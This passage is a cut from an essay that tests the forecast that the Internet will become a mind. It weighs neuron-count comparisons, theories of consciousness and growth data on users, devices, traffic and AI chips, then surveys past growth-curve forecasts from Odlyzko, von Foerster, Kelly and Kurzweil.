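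If the total number of neurons made a mind, elephants would have passed the human threshold long before we did. They are clever, but they do not write or do algebra. The elephant count comes from one animal and could be well off, as the disagreement over human brains shows, but no plausible error would bring the elephant's 257 billion neurons below the human 86 billion.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues give more weight to size in interpreting these data, arguing that human abilities reflect the large number of neurons in the cortex. The elephant fits this hypothesis well, but partly because they had already revised the hypothesis in light of the elephant data. They had earlier proposed that the best guide to ability was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together, which would put the elephant far ahead of us.

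There is good evidence that brain size matters among similar animals. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates and other mammals, and some birds. In one, the animal had to reach food inside a transparent tube by going round to the open end instead of grabbing straight at it. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted the results better than brain size relative to the body. Relative size is a poor guide elsewhere too. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains for their body size than gorillas, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that the two species' abilities do not follow that order.

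The relationship is much looser between distant groups. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees on the tube test in a 2016 study, although a raven's whole brain has only about 2 billion neurons. The test may be too easy to separate them. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, twice as many as a human. If that estimate is right, humans do not have the most cortical neurons, but it comes from small samples of tissue and a different counting method, and Herculano-Houzel expects the true number to be far lower.

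These results are consistent with each other if neuron count matters mainly among brains with a similar plan. Primates have such brains, so a primate with more cortical neurons has more of roughly the same machinery. Elephants and humans differ more in how their neurons are distributed. Total neuron count is already useless for comparing their abilities, and the Internet is far less like a human brain than an elephant's brain is.

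Surgery offers further evidence on whether a human mind needs the full human number of cortical neurons. Fiez and Stoodley mention that children can keep remarkably good language after surgeons remove or disconnect the left half of the cerebrum at an early age. Such a child has perhaps 8 billion working cortical neurons, about as many as Herculano-Houzel attributes to a gorilla.

Size may still be necessary for a mind. No animal with only a few hundred or a few thousand neurons has anything like human abilities, and a system needs enough parts to store what it knows. But the elephant shows that size is not sufficient. A network with as many parts as the human brain would meet at most one of the requirements for a mind, and it might have far more parts than it needed.

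### Intelligence and consciousness

People who ask whether the Internet will become a mind may be asking about its intelligence or its consciousness. A system is intelligent if it can solve many kinds of problem, and conscious if it has experiences. It can have one without the other. A chess program beats every grandmaster, though few people think it feels anything, and a newborn baby probably has experiences long before it can solve many problems. Kinnon's conclusion requires only intelligence, because a network could take over from humans without feeling anything, but not without being able to solve problems.

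The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the best argument for a conscious network in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists believe that everything, including the mind, is physical. They generally accept that rabbits are conscious, and Schwitzgebel argues that they should not require a conscious being to have neurons or a body in one piece. He imagines squid-like aliens whose brains are spread over detachable limbs that communicate by light, and others with colonies of insects in their heads instead of neurons. If these aliens behaved as intelligently as we do, a materialist would have little reason to deny that they were conscious.

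Yet the United States has many of the same features. Its parts exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors and defends itself and responds to events in ways that serve its goals. Schwitzgebel concludes that a consistent materialist should probably accept that it is conscious too. A materialist could resist this conclusion by pointing to a relevant difference, such as that the country's parts are themselves conscious, but his example of insect-headed aliens makes it harder to say why that should matter.

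Schwitzgebel's argument is a serious reason not to dismiss group minds as absurd, but it gives Kinnon little support. The United States has about a third of a billion people, far fewer than Kinnon's 13 billion, and the case for its consciousness rests on what those people do together. If Schwitzgebel is right, conscious groups may have existed for centuries without replacing their members, and those members are biological, not machines.

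According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on a system's causal structure rather than its number of parts. The theory's main measure, Φ (phi), is how far the present state of a whole system constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts would do separately. If signals pass through a system in only one direction, Φ is zero however many parts it has. The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, but its circuits work largely independently of one another, so the theory implies that it contributes little to consciousness. Christof Koch, the theory's best-known advocate, suggested in 2012 that it might already feel like something to be the Internet, which he estimated had about 10^19 transistors. But in 2015 he and Tononi argued that conventional digital computers would have hardly any consciousness, whatever software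 they ran, and that a group of people has none beyond that of its members. According to the theory, when systems overlap, only the most integrated one can be conscious, so if people became so closely linked that their network had experiences, they would stop having their own. Scott Aaronson pointed out that the theory also implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience.

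## What the network's growth has been

Even if a large enough network did become a mind, Kinnon's forecast would still need the growth premise to be true, and that depends on what is measured. The number of people online now grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power of the world's AI chips more than triples each year.

### People

Kinnon counted people as the network's nodes, and the standard figures for the number of people online come from the ITU, a UN agency. According to Our World in Data, the ITU counts anyone who has used the internet in the last three months, from any place and on any device. Someone who borrows a phone to go online once every three months therefore counts the same as someone who works online all day.

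ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the Internet in 2026. In 2005 the number was just over 1 billion, or 15%, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report on the same figures. MarkJ (2011), in *ITU Reports 2.08 Billion World Internet Users Out of 6.8 Billion People*, gives 2.08 billion at the end of 2010 and quotes ITU's head as saying there were 250 million at the start of 2000. According to ITU's *Statistics* page, 1.3 billion people came online between 2020 and 2025, which implies about 4.7 billion users in 2020.

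| Period | Users at start and end | Average gain per year | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2000 to end of 2005 | 0.25 to 1.0 billion | 130 million | 26% | 3 years |
| 2005 to 2010 | 1.0 to 2.1 billion | 210 million | 15% | 5 years |
| 2010 to 2020 | 2.1 to 4.7 billion | 260 million | 8.5% | 8.5 years |
| 2020 to 2025 | 4.7 to 6.0 billion | 260 million | 5% | 14 years |
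| 2025 to 2026 | 6.1 to 6.3 billion | 200 million | 3% | 21 years |

The percentage growth rate has fallen in every period, while the number of users has risen by about 200 to 260 million a year since 2005. Growth over these two decades has therefore been much closer to linear than exponential.

Kinnon had some reason to think otherwise. ITU (2010) had announced that the number of users had doubled in five years, or growth of 15% a year. But in the last of those years the number rose only from 1.86 to 2.08 billion, or 12%. That single figure was weak evidence that growth was slowing. With a doubling every five years, Kinnon's network would have reached 13 billion at the end of 2025. The actual number that year was 6.1 billion, less than half as many.

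These figures also give a rough estimate of the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the share of people online rises. Between 2005 and 2010, when on average a little over a fifth of the world was online, the number of users grew by 15% a year. Between 2020 and 2025, when about two-thirds were online, it grew by 5% a year. A line through those two points gives a growth rate of 3% for today, close to the actual rate, and reaches zero when about 90% of people are online.

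Fits like this tend to put the ceiling too low, and this one probably does, because 93% of people in high-income countries are already online. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) treats 95% as universal use, since some people may never want to connect. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s. If 95% of people are online then, there will be just under 10 billion users, so the number of users will never double again.

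Most of the remaining growth will come from poorer countries. In the least developed countries, only about a third of people were online in 2025, and the number of users was growing by 7.4% a year. Even that is half the worldwide growth rate between 2005 and 2010.

The latest growth rate is less certain than it looks. Because both numbers are rounded, a rise from 6.1 to 6.3 billion could be anything from 1.6% to 5%. ITU used unrounded figures to calculate growth of 2.9% for 2024 and 3.3% for 2025. It also revises old estimates when countries send new data. It raised its figure for 2024 from 5.5 to 5.8 billion, a larger change than the 240 million people it estimates came online the year after. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of people online in low-income countries jumped from 23% to 32%, while the share of city dwellers online fell from 85% to 82%. Revisions probably explain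 most of both changes, since it is unlikely that so many people in poor countries came online in a single year or that so many city dwellers gave up the Internet. But no plausible revision would restore growth of 15% a year, which would now require more than 900 million new users annually.

### Subscriptions, hosts and devices

The number of mobile phone subscriptions can exceed the population, because some people have several and some subscriptions are for machines, but its growth has still slowed. Subscriptions rose from 500 million at the start of 2000 to 5.3 billion at the end of 2010, or about 24% a year. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) puts them at 9.2 billion in 2025, or 112 for every 100 people, so they have grown by less than 4% a year since 2010.

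Networks can also shrink. The same publication reports that fixed telephone lines peaked in 2006 at 19 for every 100 people, and that their number has fallen by 3% a year over the past five years. A logistic curve cannot represent this decline, because it only rises towards its ceiling.

Kurzweil's chart of the Internet showed the number of hosts, which are computers with their own place on the network. The Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit organisation, surveyed hosts until January 2019 by counting the addresses in the older numbering system, IPv4, that had been given a name. It found about 72 million hosts in January 2000, 318 million in 2005 and 733 million in 2010. Growth was 35% a year in the first five years and 18% a year in the next five. The count reached about 1.01 billion in 2014 and was almost the same in 2019. If growth had continued at the 2005–2010 rate, the count would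 have been more than 3 billion by 2019.

The host count levelled off largely because of how the surveyors counted, so the plateau does not mean that people stopped connecting computers. IPv4 has only 4.3 billion addresses, and the central reserve of unassigned ones ran out in 2011. The phones and laptops in a home usually share one address, so the surveyors could not count them separately. They also left out IPv6, the newer numbering system.

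Device counts are meant to include everything the host survey missed. In 2010 Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of Ericsson, predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020, and Cisco published the same forecast a year later. Both companies sell network equipment and stood to gain if their customers believed the forecast. Cisco started from 12.5 billion devices in 2010, so its forecast assumed a doubling every five years. IoT Analytics, a market-research firm, estimated about 21.7 billion connected devices at the end of 2020, including phones and computers, less than half the forecast.

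The number of connected devices is still growing quickly. According to IoT Analytics, the number of connected things other than phones and computers grew from 11.7 billion in 2020 to about 21 billion in 2025, or about 12% a year. These figures are estimates, partly because nobody can count every device. The firm also has an interest in the result, since it sells research to companies that hope to profit from connected devices. The total also depends on what is counted. It would be far larger if it included the simple radio tags on clothes in shops, while Ericsson (2026) counts only things connected through mobile phone networks and expects nearly 8 billion of them by the end of 2031.

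The number of devices isn't limited by the size of the population, as the number of users is. If 10 billion people had a hundred devices each, there would be a trillion devices, about five doublings from today's number. At 12% a year that would take about thirty years, and growth would probably slow before then. The assumption of continued growth is therefore much safer for devices than for people.

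But the resulting dates are awkward for Kinnon's argument. By Cisco's count, the number of devices passed 13 billion, his figure for neurons, in about 2011, before he wrote. Adding about 10 billion phones and computers to the other devices gives 31 billion in 2025, and with 12% annual growth the total would pass 86 billion in about 2034. A supporter of his argument could take 2034 as the new date, but would have to explain why a mind should appear at 86 billion devices when none did at 13 billion.

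### Pages, links and traffic

Russell expected only the links to keep multiplying, so the plateau in users does not refute him. Testing his prediction would require a count of links.

Nobody has a reliable growth rate for the network, even for hyperlinks. In 2008 Google said that it had found a trillion different web addresses, but that the true number of pages was in a sense infinite. An online calendar with a "next day" button, for example, can generate new pages endlessly. Any total, and therefore any growth rate, depends on where the counting stops.

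Researchers at the University of Mannheim mapped a large sample of the Web from 2012 and found 128 billion hyperlinks among 3.5 billion pages, or about 37 per page. Kelly had assumed 62 per page. Using the Mannheim average instead lowers his estimate of 55 trillion links by 40%, although the two samples may not be comparable. Netcraft, a company that surveys websites, first counted a billion websites in 2014 and has found between one and two billion in most years since, of which fewer than a fifth are active. These surveys count websites rather than links, but they don't support the idea that the Web is still doubling every few years.

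Cisco's estimates imply that Internet traffic nearly doubled every year from 2000 to 2005, then grew by about 49% a year until 2010 and 27% a year until 2015. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most* (2025) puts traffic in 2025 at 7.3 zettabytes (7.3 billion terabytes) over fixed connections and 1.5 zettabytes over mobile networks. Together, that is about 1.5 terabytes per user. Since 2021, fixed traffic has grown by 16% a year on average and mobile traffic by 19%.

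ITU's *Growth in Internet traffic remains strong, with mobile broadband data growing faster* (2024), the previous edition, put these averages at 15.2% and 19.6%, so the rates are roughly steady for now. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, measured similar growth on its own network, 17% in 2024 and 19% in 2025. Traffic is still growing exponentially, or close to it, but it doubles every four to five years instead of every year.

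Growth has slowed the most in mobile traffic, from nearly 100% a year in 2018 to between 20% and 25% in 2024, according to ComCom's *Mobile data traffic* (2025), which uses Ericsson's figures. Ericsson's *Mobile traffic update* shows the total rising from just over 30 exabytes a month in the second quarter of 2019 to 220 in the same quarter of 2026 (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). The growth rate has risen slightly since early 2025, and Ericsson (2026) puts it at 22% for the third quarter of 2026. But the company expects traffic to increase only 2.4-fold by 2032, an average of about 16% a year. A seller of network equipment has little reason to underestimate demand, so this forecast of a slowdown deserves some weight.

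Traffic is not a fair substitute for links, because more data doesn't necessarily mean more communication among the parts. Video makes up almost 80% of mobile data, and about 90% of a typical mobile network's traffic flows towards the user. In this respect the growing network looks more like television than like a brain. If everyone switched to sharper video tomorrow, traffic would rise sharply without any new connections between people.

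On one operator's network, Ericsson found that AI services accounted for 0.31% of mobile data, up from 0.06% eighteen months earlier, and that uploads made up 30% of their traffic. The company warned against assuming the same growth elsewhere. Early growth is also a poor guide to later growth, because a share that kept rising fivefold every eighteen months would exceed 100% within six years.

One can estimate a ceiling for video traffic without fitting a curve. If all 8.3 billion people watched high-resolution video around the clock at 25 megabits per second, they would use about 820 zettabytes a year, or about 93 times the traffic of 2025. Reaching that level would take six and a half doublings, or about thirty years at current growth rates. Actual demand from viewers will presumably stop well short of it. Traffic between machines could grow past this limit, because no one has to watch it.

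### Computing power

The number of chips built for AI is growing far faster than anything else in this comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates their total computing power from the revenue and sales of the companies that design them. In early 2025 it found that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. A year later it included the other major designers and found that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The two estimates show no sign of a slowdown, but they do not prove that growth has sped up, because they cover different sets of chips.

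By early 2026 the total was equivalent to about 15 million Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022 that performs roughly 10^15 calculations per second. This is an estimate of chips sold, some of which may be in warehouses or not yet have electricity. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the trend would reach the same total only seven months earlier or later.

Most of the growth comes from spending. If a dollar buys a third more computing every year, a 3.3-fold annual increase in computing requires companies to spend about 2.5 times as much each year. If they started at half a percent of the world's economic output, they would be spending all of it in less than six years. The present rate therefore cannot last for long, though computing would continue to grow more slowly as chips became cheaper.

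### Changing the measure

| Measure | Earlier growth per year | Latest growth per year | Likely ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People online | 26% (2000–2005) | about 3% | just under 10 billion |
| Mobile subscriptions | 24% (2000–2010) | under 4% (average since 2010) | unclear, but already above the population |
| Hosts with IPv4 names | 35% (2000–2005) | 0% (2014–2019) | at most 4.3 billion addresses |
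| Devices other than phones and computers | not comparable | about 12% | perhaps a trillion |
| Traffic | about 94% (2000–2005) | 16–19% | some 820 zettabytes a year for video, none known for machines |
| AI computing power | 130% (Nvidia, from 2019) | 230% (all major designers, from 2022) | spending, chip production and electricity |

The growth premise is now false for the people Kinnon counted but true, at least for the moment, for computing power. The seven-month doubling time for the stock of chips can't be used to date the 2.7 doublings that Kinnon's network needed. It would give a figure of nineteen months, but those doublings are in the number of people, not chips.

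To be consistent, the argument must also measure its threshold in calculations. By Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for a brain, a single H100 equals about ten brains, if one instruction counts as one calculation. By Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, the world's AI chips together equalled about 750,000 brains in early 2026. On either estimate, the world's AI chips passed the power of one brain long ago. Matching ten billion brains on Kurzweil's estimate would take another 13.7 doublings, or about eight years at the present rate. That date is near, but spending on chips would consume the world's entire economic output before then unless chips become cheaper much faster.

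Measuring computing power also changes what the argument is about. If a company disconnected a data centre from the public Internet, its chips would calculate as quickly as before. They exchange enormous amounts of data, but mostly with other chips in the same building, and the world's chips belong to competing companies that do not run them as one machine. Their number grows because those companies decide to buy more, and what they can do depends on the programs that engineers run on them. There may be good reasons to expect a successor to come from these chips and programs, but it would be a product of the AI industry, not the self-assembling mind that Kinnon predicted.

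## How forecasts from growth curves have turned out

The world's stock of AI chips has recently doubled every seven months, and it is easy to extrapolate that trend to the middle of the century. People have made forecasts from similar trends before, and some of the dates they predicted have now passed.

### Traffic that doubled every three months

Odlyzko's paper *Internet growth*, written at AT&T's research laboratories, showed that Internet traffic had doubled every three or four months only in 1995 and 1996. Otherwise it had roughly doubled every year. In the late 1990s, it was widely believed that traffic was still doubling every three or four months.

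In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002), Odlyzko estimated the traffic on US backbones, the network's main long-distance lines. The last column follows from his figures.

| December | Terabytes a month | Growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | |
| 1994 | 16 | 2-fold |
| 1996 | 1,500 | nearly 10-fold |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 1.8- to 2.3-fold |
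| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2-fold |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | about 2-fold |

The figures up to 1994 come from careful measurements of a backbone funded by the US government. After that, private companies ran the backbones and mostly didn't publish their statistics, so Odlyzko had to estimate the later figures from limited evidence.

But anyone could see without secret statistics that the popular claim was wrong. Traffic that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, so six years of such growth from the end of 1994 would have multiplied it by 16^6, or almost 17 million. The backbones carried about 15 terabytes a month at the start, so by the end of 2000 they would have carried about 240 exabytes a month. Odlyzko generously assumed 500 million users worldwide, which gives each of them about 1.5 megabits a second around the clock, enough for reasonably good video.

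Most users at the time had modems that carried at most 28 kilobits a second. They typically went online for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5 kilobits a second while connected. Spread over 24 hours, that is about 200 bits a second, or roughly 1/7,000 of what the claim required. The table's estimate of actual traffic shows a similar gap, since 240 exabytes is 7,000 to 12,000 times what the backbones carried in December 2000.

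A claimed growth rate can also be checked by projecting it backwards. The network company UUNET had perhaps 250,000 miles of a standard high-speed line at the end of 2000, and its chief scientist had said that its capacity must grow eightfold every year. Odlyzko pointed out in *Internet growth myths* that if UUNET had grown that fast since 1994, it would have started with an eighth of a mile. He counted seven years of growth instead of six. The correct figure is about one mile, which is still too little for a national network.

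Well-placed people repeated the claim anyway. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, cited the claim to financial analysts as proof that fibre supply could not keep up with demand. In September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer said that usage had doubled every three months for five years. The chairman of London's main Internet exchange said its traffic doubled about every hundred days, but the exchange's own statistics implied 180 to 230 days.

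Odlyzko asked members of a mailing list for network operators why engineers had not corrected the claim, and summarised their answers in NANOG's *off-topic*. Newcomers at small companies often believed it because their own traffic was growing that fast. One had seen a thousandfold increase in two years. Veterans at large companies knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but some did not want to embarrass colleagues, and others found it useful when asking for money.

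AT&T's Internet managers had been telling customers that Internet traffic grew tenfold a year. At a meeting, Odlyzko convinced them that it only doubled. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was rising rather than collapsing, yet many people at the meeting seemed disappointed.

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies in the United States expanded their long-distance fibre mileage fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. Investors lost fortunes, and many telecommunications companies went bankrupt. Odlyzko blames the bubble largely on unrealistic expectations, though fraud also played a part at WorldCom, which owned UUNET.

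He identified another error besides the growth rate. In 1997 the Internet accounted for only a tenth of the bandwidth on long-distance networks. Telephone calls took 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and private data lines took the other 45% and were growing by 40%. At those rates, with Internet traffic doubling annually, total demand would quadruple in four years. If Internet traffic had grown sixteenfold every year, total demand would have risen more than 6,500-fold, and even the 500-fold expansion would have been far too small. The expansion was therefore a sensible decision for executives who believed the false claim about growth.

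### The population that became infinite

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula in *Science* for the population of the world:

**population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99**

The growth formula in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" has an exponent of almost 1, so it gives the world's population as roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, when the result becomes infinite. The exact day in the title, which was lead author Heinz von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, since the estimated date had an error of 5.5 years either way.

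This curve is a hyperbola, which grows even faster than an exponential. Von Foerster and his students reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate. More people might therefore be better at overcoming the hazards that limit other species. If the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population *N*, then

**dN/dt = N²/C, which gives N = C/(t₀ − t)**

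where *C* is a constant and *t*₀ is the final date. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. With 64 years left, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after that 16, and the one after that 8, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end.

The formula matched 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of 7%. For decades afterwards, its forecasts also stayed close to the figures the United Nations now gives for those years.

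| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

Critics wrote to *Science* to call von Foerster's forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The forecast did eventually fail, as they expected. But in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts, as the historian Alan MacEachern notes in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

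Later writers disagree about when the forecast failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the departure from the forecast a few years after 1960, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts it in the late 1970s. SciTechDaily gives 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the forecast in 1994.

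Most of the disagreement disappears if the growth rate and the total are considered separately. The growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026). The formula required only about 1.6% that year, so the population was getting ahead of the forecast. By the late 1970s the actual rate had dropped to about 1.8%, while the formula required about 2% and rising. The population's lead then began to shrink, and it was gone by about 1994. In 1987 the total alone still made the forecast look good, although growth had been too slow for it for about ten years.

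Von Foerster and his students correctly assumed that cooperation helps people to survive, but the forecast failed because parents chose smaller families as more children survived and contraception and schooling spread. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

UA.News describes the forecast as exponential, but it was hyperbolic, meaning that it assumed the growth rate itself would keep rising. An exponential forecast would have been much more accurate. Growth of 2% a year from 3 billion in 1960 would have brought the population to about 11 billion in 2026, a third more than the actual figure of about 8.3 billion, whereas the hyperbola reached infinity. Kurzweil's "double" exponential growth also assumes a rising growth rate and so carries the same risk, though it never reaches infinity.

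Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used modern data to refit the curve, which had seemed to cover two thousand years of growth. He found that a hyperbola fits well only from about 1700 to 2000 and would reach infinity in 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a slower curve, and the change came around the start of the Industrial Revolution.

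Yakovenko then modified his formula so that the population no longer reaches infinity. In the new version, it peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines. The UN estimates that the population is already larger than that. The UN's figures are slightly higher than the World Bank's, which he used, but the population is still growing by about 70 million a year, so his peak is almost certainly too low. He derived it from the shape of the curve rather than from data on births, as Modis did with several of his ceilings.

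Von Foerster probably did not expect his forecast to come true. Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek, with a serious point about how societies regulate themselves. When the predicted day came, the economist Javier Birchenall called the forecast a provocative warning rather than a literal prophecy, and the demographer Peter McDonald said that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

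Researchers also marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), they discussed warnings that had prompted people to act, such as those about the ozone layer. Such a forecast can turn out wrong because people heeded it. This is unlikely to explain why the 1960 formula failed, though, since few couples can have read it before deciding how many children to have.

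### Six billion human brains

Kevin Kelly's forecast for the "One Machine", his name for all the world's connected computers, has until 2040 to come true. In *Dimensions of the One Machine*, he rated the Machine of 2007 at one "Human Brain" and expected it to exceed 6 billion Human Brains between 2020 and 2040. Nearly eight months later, in *Infoporn*, Kelly (2008) gave only the later date and raised the target to 7 billion, an increase of less than a quarter of a doubling.

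In a talk that Wild Culture transcribed, he contrasted the Machine with a human brain, which "isn't doubling every two years", and went straight on to 6 billion brains by 2040. These two statements do not fit together. There are 33 years between 2007 and 2040, enough for 16.5 doublings at that rate, and

**2^16.5 ≈ 93,000**

Reaching 6 billion takes 32.5 doublings. The Machine would have had to double every five months to get there by 2020, and must double about once a year to get there by 2040. If it doubled every two years, it would get there in 2072.

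A charitable reading of Kelly's forecast counts growth in both the power and the number of computers, since he wrote that both were increasing. If each doubles every two years, their combined power doubles every year, and the Machine reaches the power of 8.6 billion human brains by 2040. But the number of personal computers would by then have to grow from the 1.2 billion he counted to about 110 trillion, or some 12,000 for every person.

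Scoring the forecast so far requires an estimate of the brain's capacity in calculations per second, which Kelly did not give. In 2020, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating this. He thought that 10^15 calculations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be necessary. One of his methods, based on what neurons and synapses do, gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17.

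In early 2026 the world's AI chips could together perform about 1.5 × 10^22 calculations per second.

| Calculations per second in one brain | Brains in early 2026 | Doublings left to 6 billion | Date if doubling every 7 months | Date if doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.5 billion | 2 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 10^15 | 15 million | 8.6 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10^17 | 150,000 | 15.3 | 2035 | 2041 |
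| 10^21 | 15 | 28.6 | 2042 | 2054 |

Kelly's Machine also includes phones and ordinary computers. Several billion of them, at around a trillion calculations per second each, would increase its total by perhaps half, which is less than one doubling. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the Machine must still grow about 400-fold to reach the target, which it could do by 2040 even if growth slows to one doubling every 18 months. Kelly's forecast is unproven but quite possibly right.

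If Kelly's forecast does come true, that will be partly luck, because two errors have largely cancelled out. His starting point was thousands of times too low, and his stated growth rate was too slow to reach his target. The headline of his 2008 article puts the Machine's computing power at 12 million teraflops, or 1.2 × 10^19 calculations per second, which is close to an independent estimate for 2007 by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López. By Carlsmith's central figure, that equals 12,000 brains rather than one. Growing from 12,000 brains to 6 billion by 2040 requires a doubling every 20 months, and the total has doubled about that often since. The comparison is rough, because AI chips reach their highest speeds with less precise arithmetic.

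Even if Kelly's forecast proved entirely correct, it would tell us little about minds. In the talk, he claimed only that the Machine would exceed humanity's processing power "in raw bits and stuff", and he expected it to be intelligent but not conscious.

### Kurzweil's scorecard

In 2010, Ray Kurzweil graded 147 predictions about 2009 that he had published in 1999. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. By his count, 86% were at least essentially correct.

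Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge predictions from the same book. Their verdicts on the predictions for 2009 split roughly evenly between right and wrong. A group of 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements about 2019 and rated more than half of them plainly false.

The volunteers were not experts in every subject, but they had no stake in the result, so their scores deserve more weight than Kurzweil's. The gap between the two scores for 2009 also shows how much vague wording leaves to interpretation. Whether people commonly have computers in their clothing, for example, depends on whether a phone in a jacket pocket counts. Other predictions were clear enough to be judged wrong. Kurzweil expected the economy to expand continuously through the decade before 2009, but that decade included the worst recession since the 1930s.

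Most of these statements required not only extending a curve but also guessing what people would do with the technology. For example, he predicted that they would rarely use paper books by 2019. His forecast about chess is a fairer test of extrapolation. In a 1990 book he extended the rising ratings of chess programs and concluded that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The ratings measured playing strength directly, so he did not have to guess how much ability a given amount of computing would produce.

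Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power have done less well. He expected a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, to match the brain in 2019 by performing 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2019 that sum was worth about $6,000 and bought roughly five of the best graphics cards for home computers. Together they could perform about 5 × 10^14 low-precision calculations per second, a fortieth of his figure. If computing power doubles every 18 months, his forecast was about eight years early. But the cards were only one doubling short of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10^15 calculations per second, so the forecast counts as a failure only if one accepts Kurzweil's own estimate.

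### Sixty-two technologies

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember the triumphs and disasters. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik tested extrapolation systematically, with data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. They used a method called hindcasting, in which they chose a past year, fitted a formula only to data from before it, forecast the costs of later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for other years and formulas.

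They compared six formulas. A generalised Moore's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles:

**Moore: cost = A × e^(−mt)**

**Wright: cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)**

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They performed similarly because production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law predicts that cost will fall as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with *m* equal to *wg*.

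If Wright's law describes the real cause, chips get cheaper because companies make more of them, so prices will fall more slowly once production stops growing exponentially. Forecasts that rely on cheaper chips to keep total computing power growing after spending levels off would then be too high if they assume prices will keep falling at the old rate.

Farmer and François Lafond asked in 2016 how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with a trend:

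**y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock**

Here *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and the shocks are random with a standard deviation of *K*. A shock moves the cost permanently, so the forecast starts from the latest cost instead of returning to an old trend line. If a forecaster estimates *μ* from *m* years of changes and looks *τ* years ahead, then in the simplest version of the model

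**variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out, and the second from misjudging the trend. An error in the yearly rate adds up in the same direction every year, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of the horizon. The second term is larger once forecasters look further ahead than their data reach back.

Suppose shocks typically move costs by 15% a year, which is about what Farmer and Lafond found for solar panels. About two-thirds of outcomes should then fall within these factors of the forecast:

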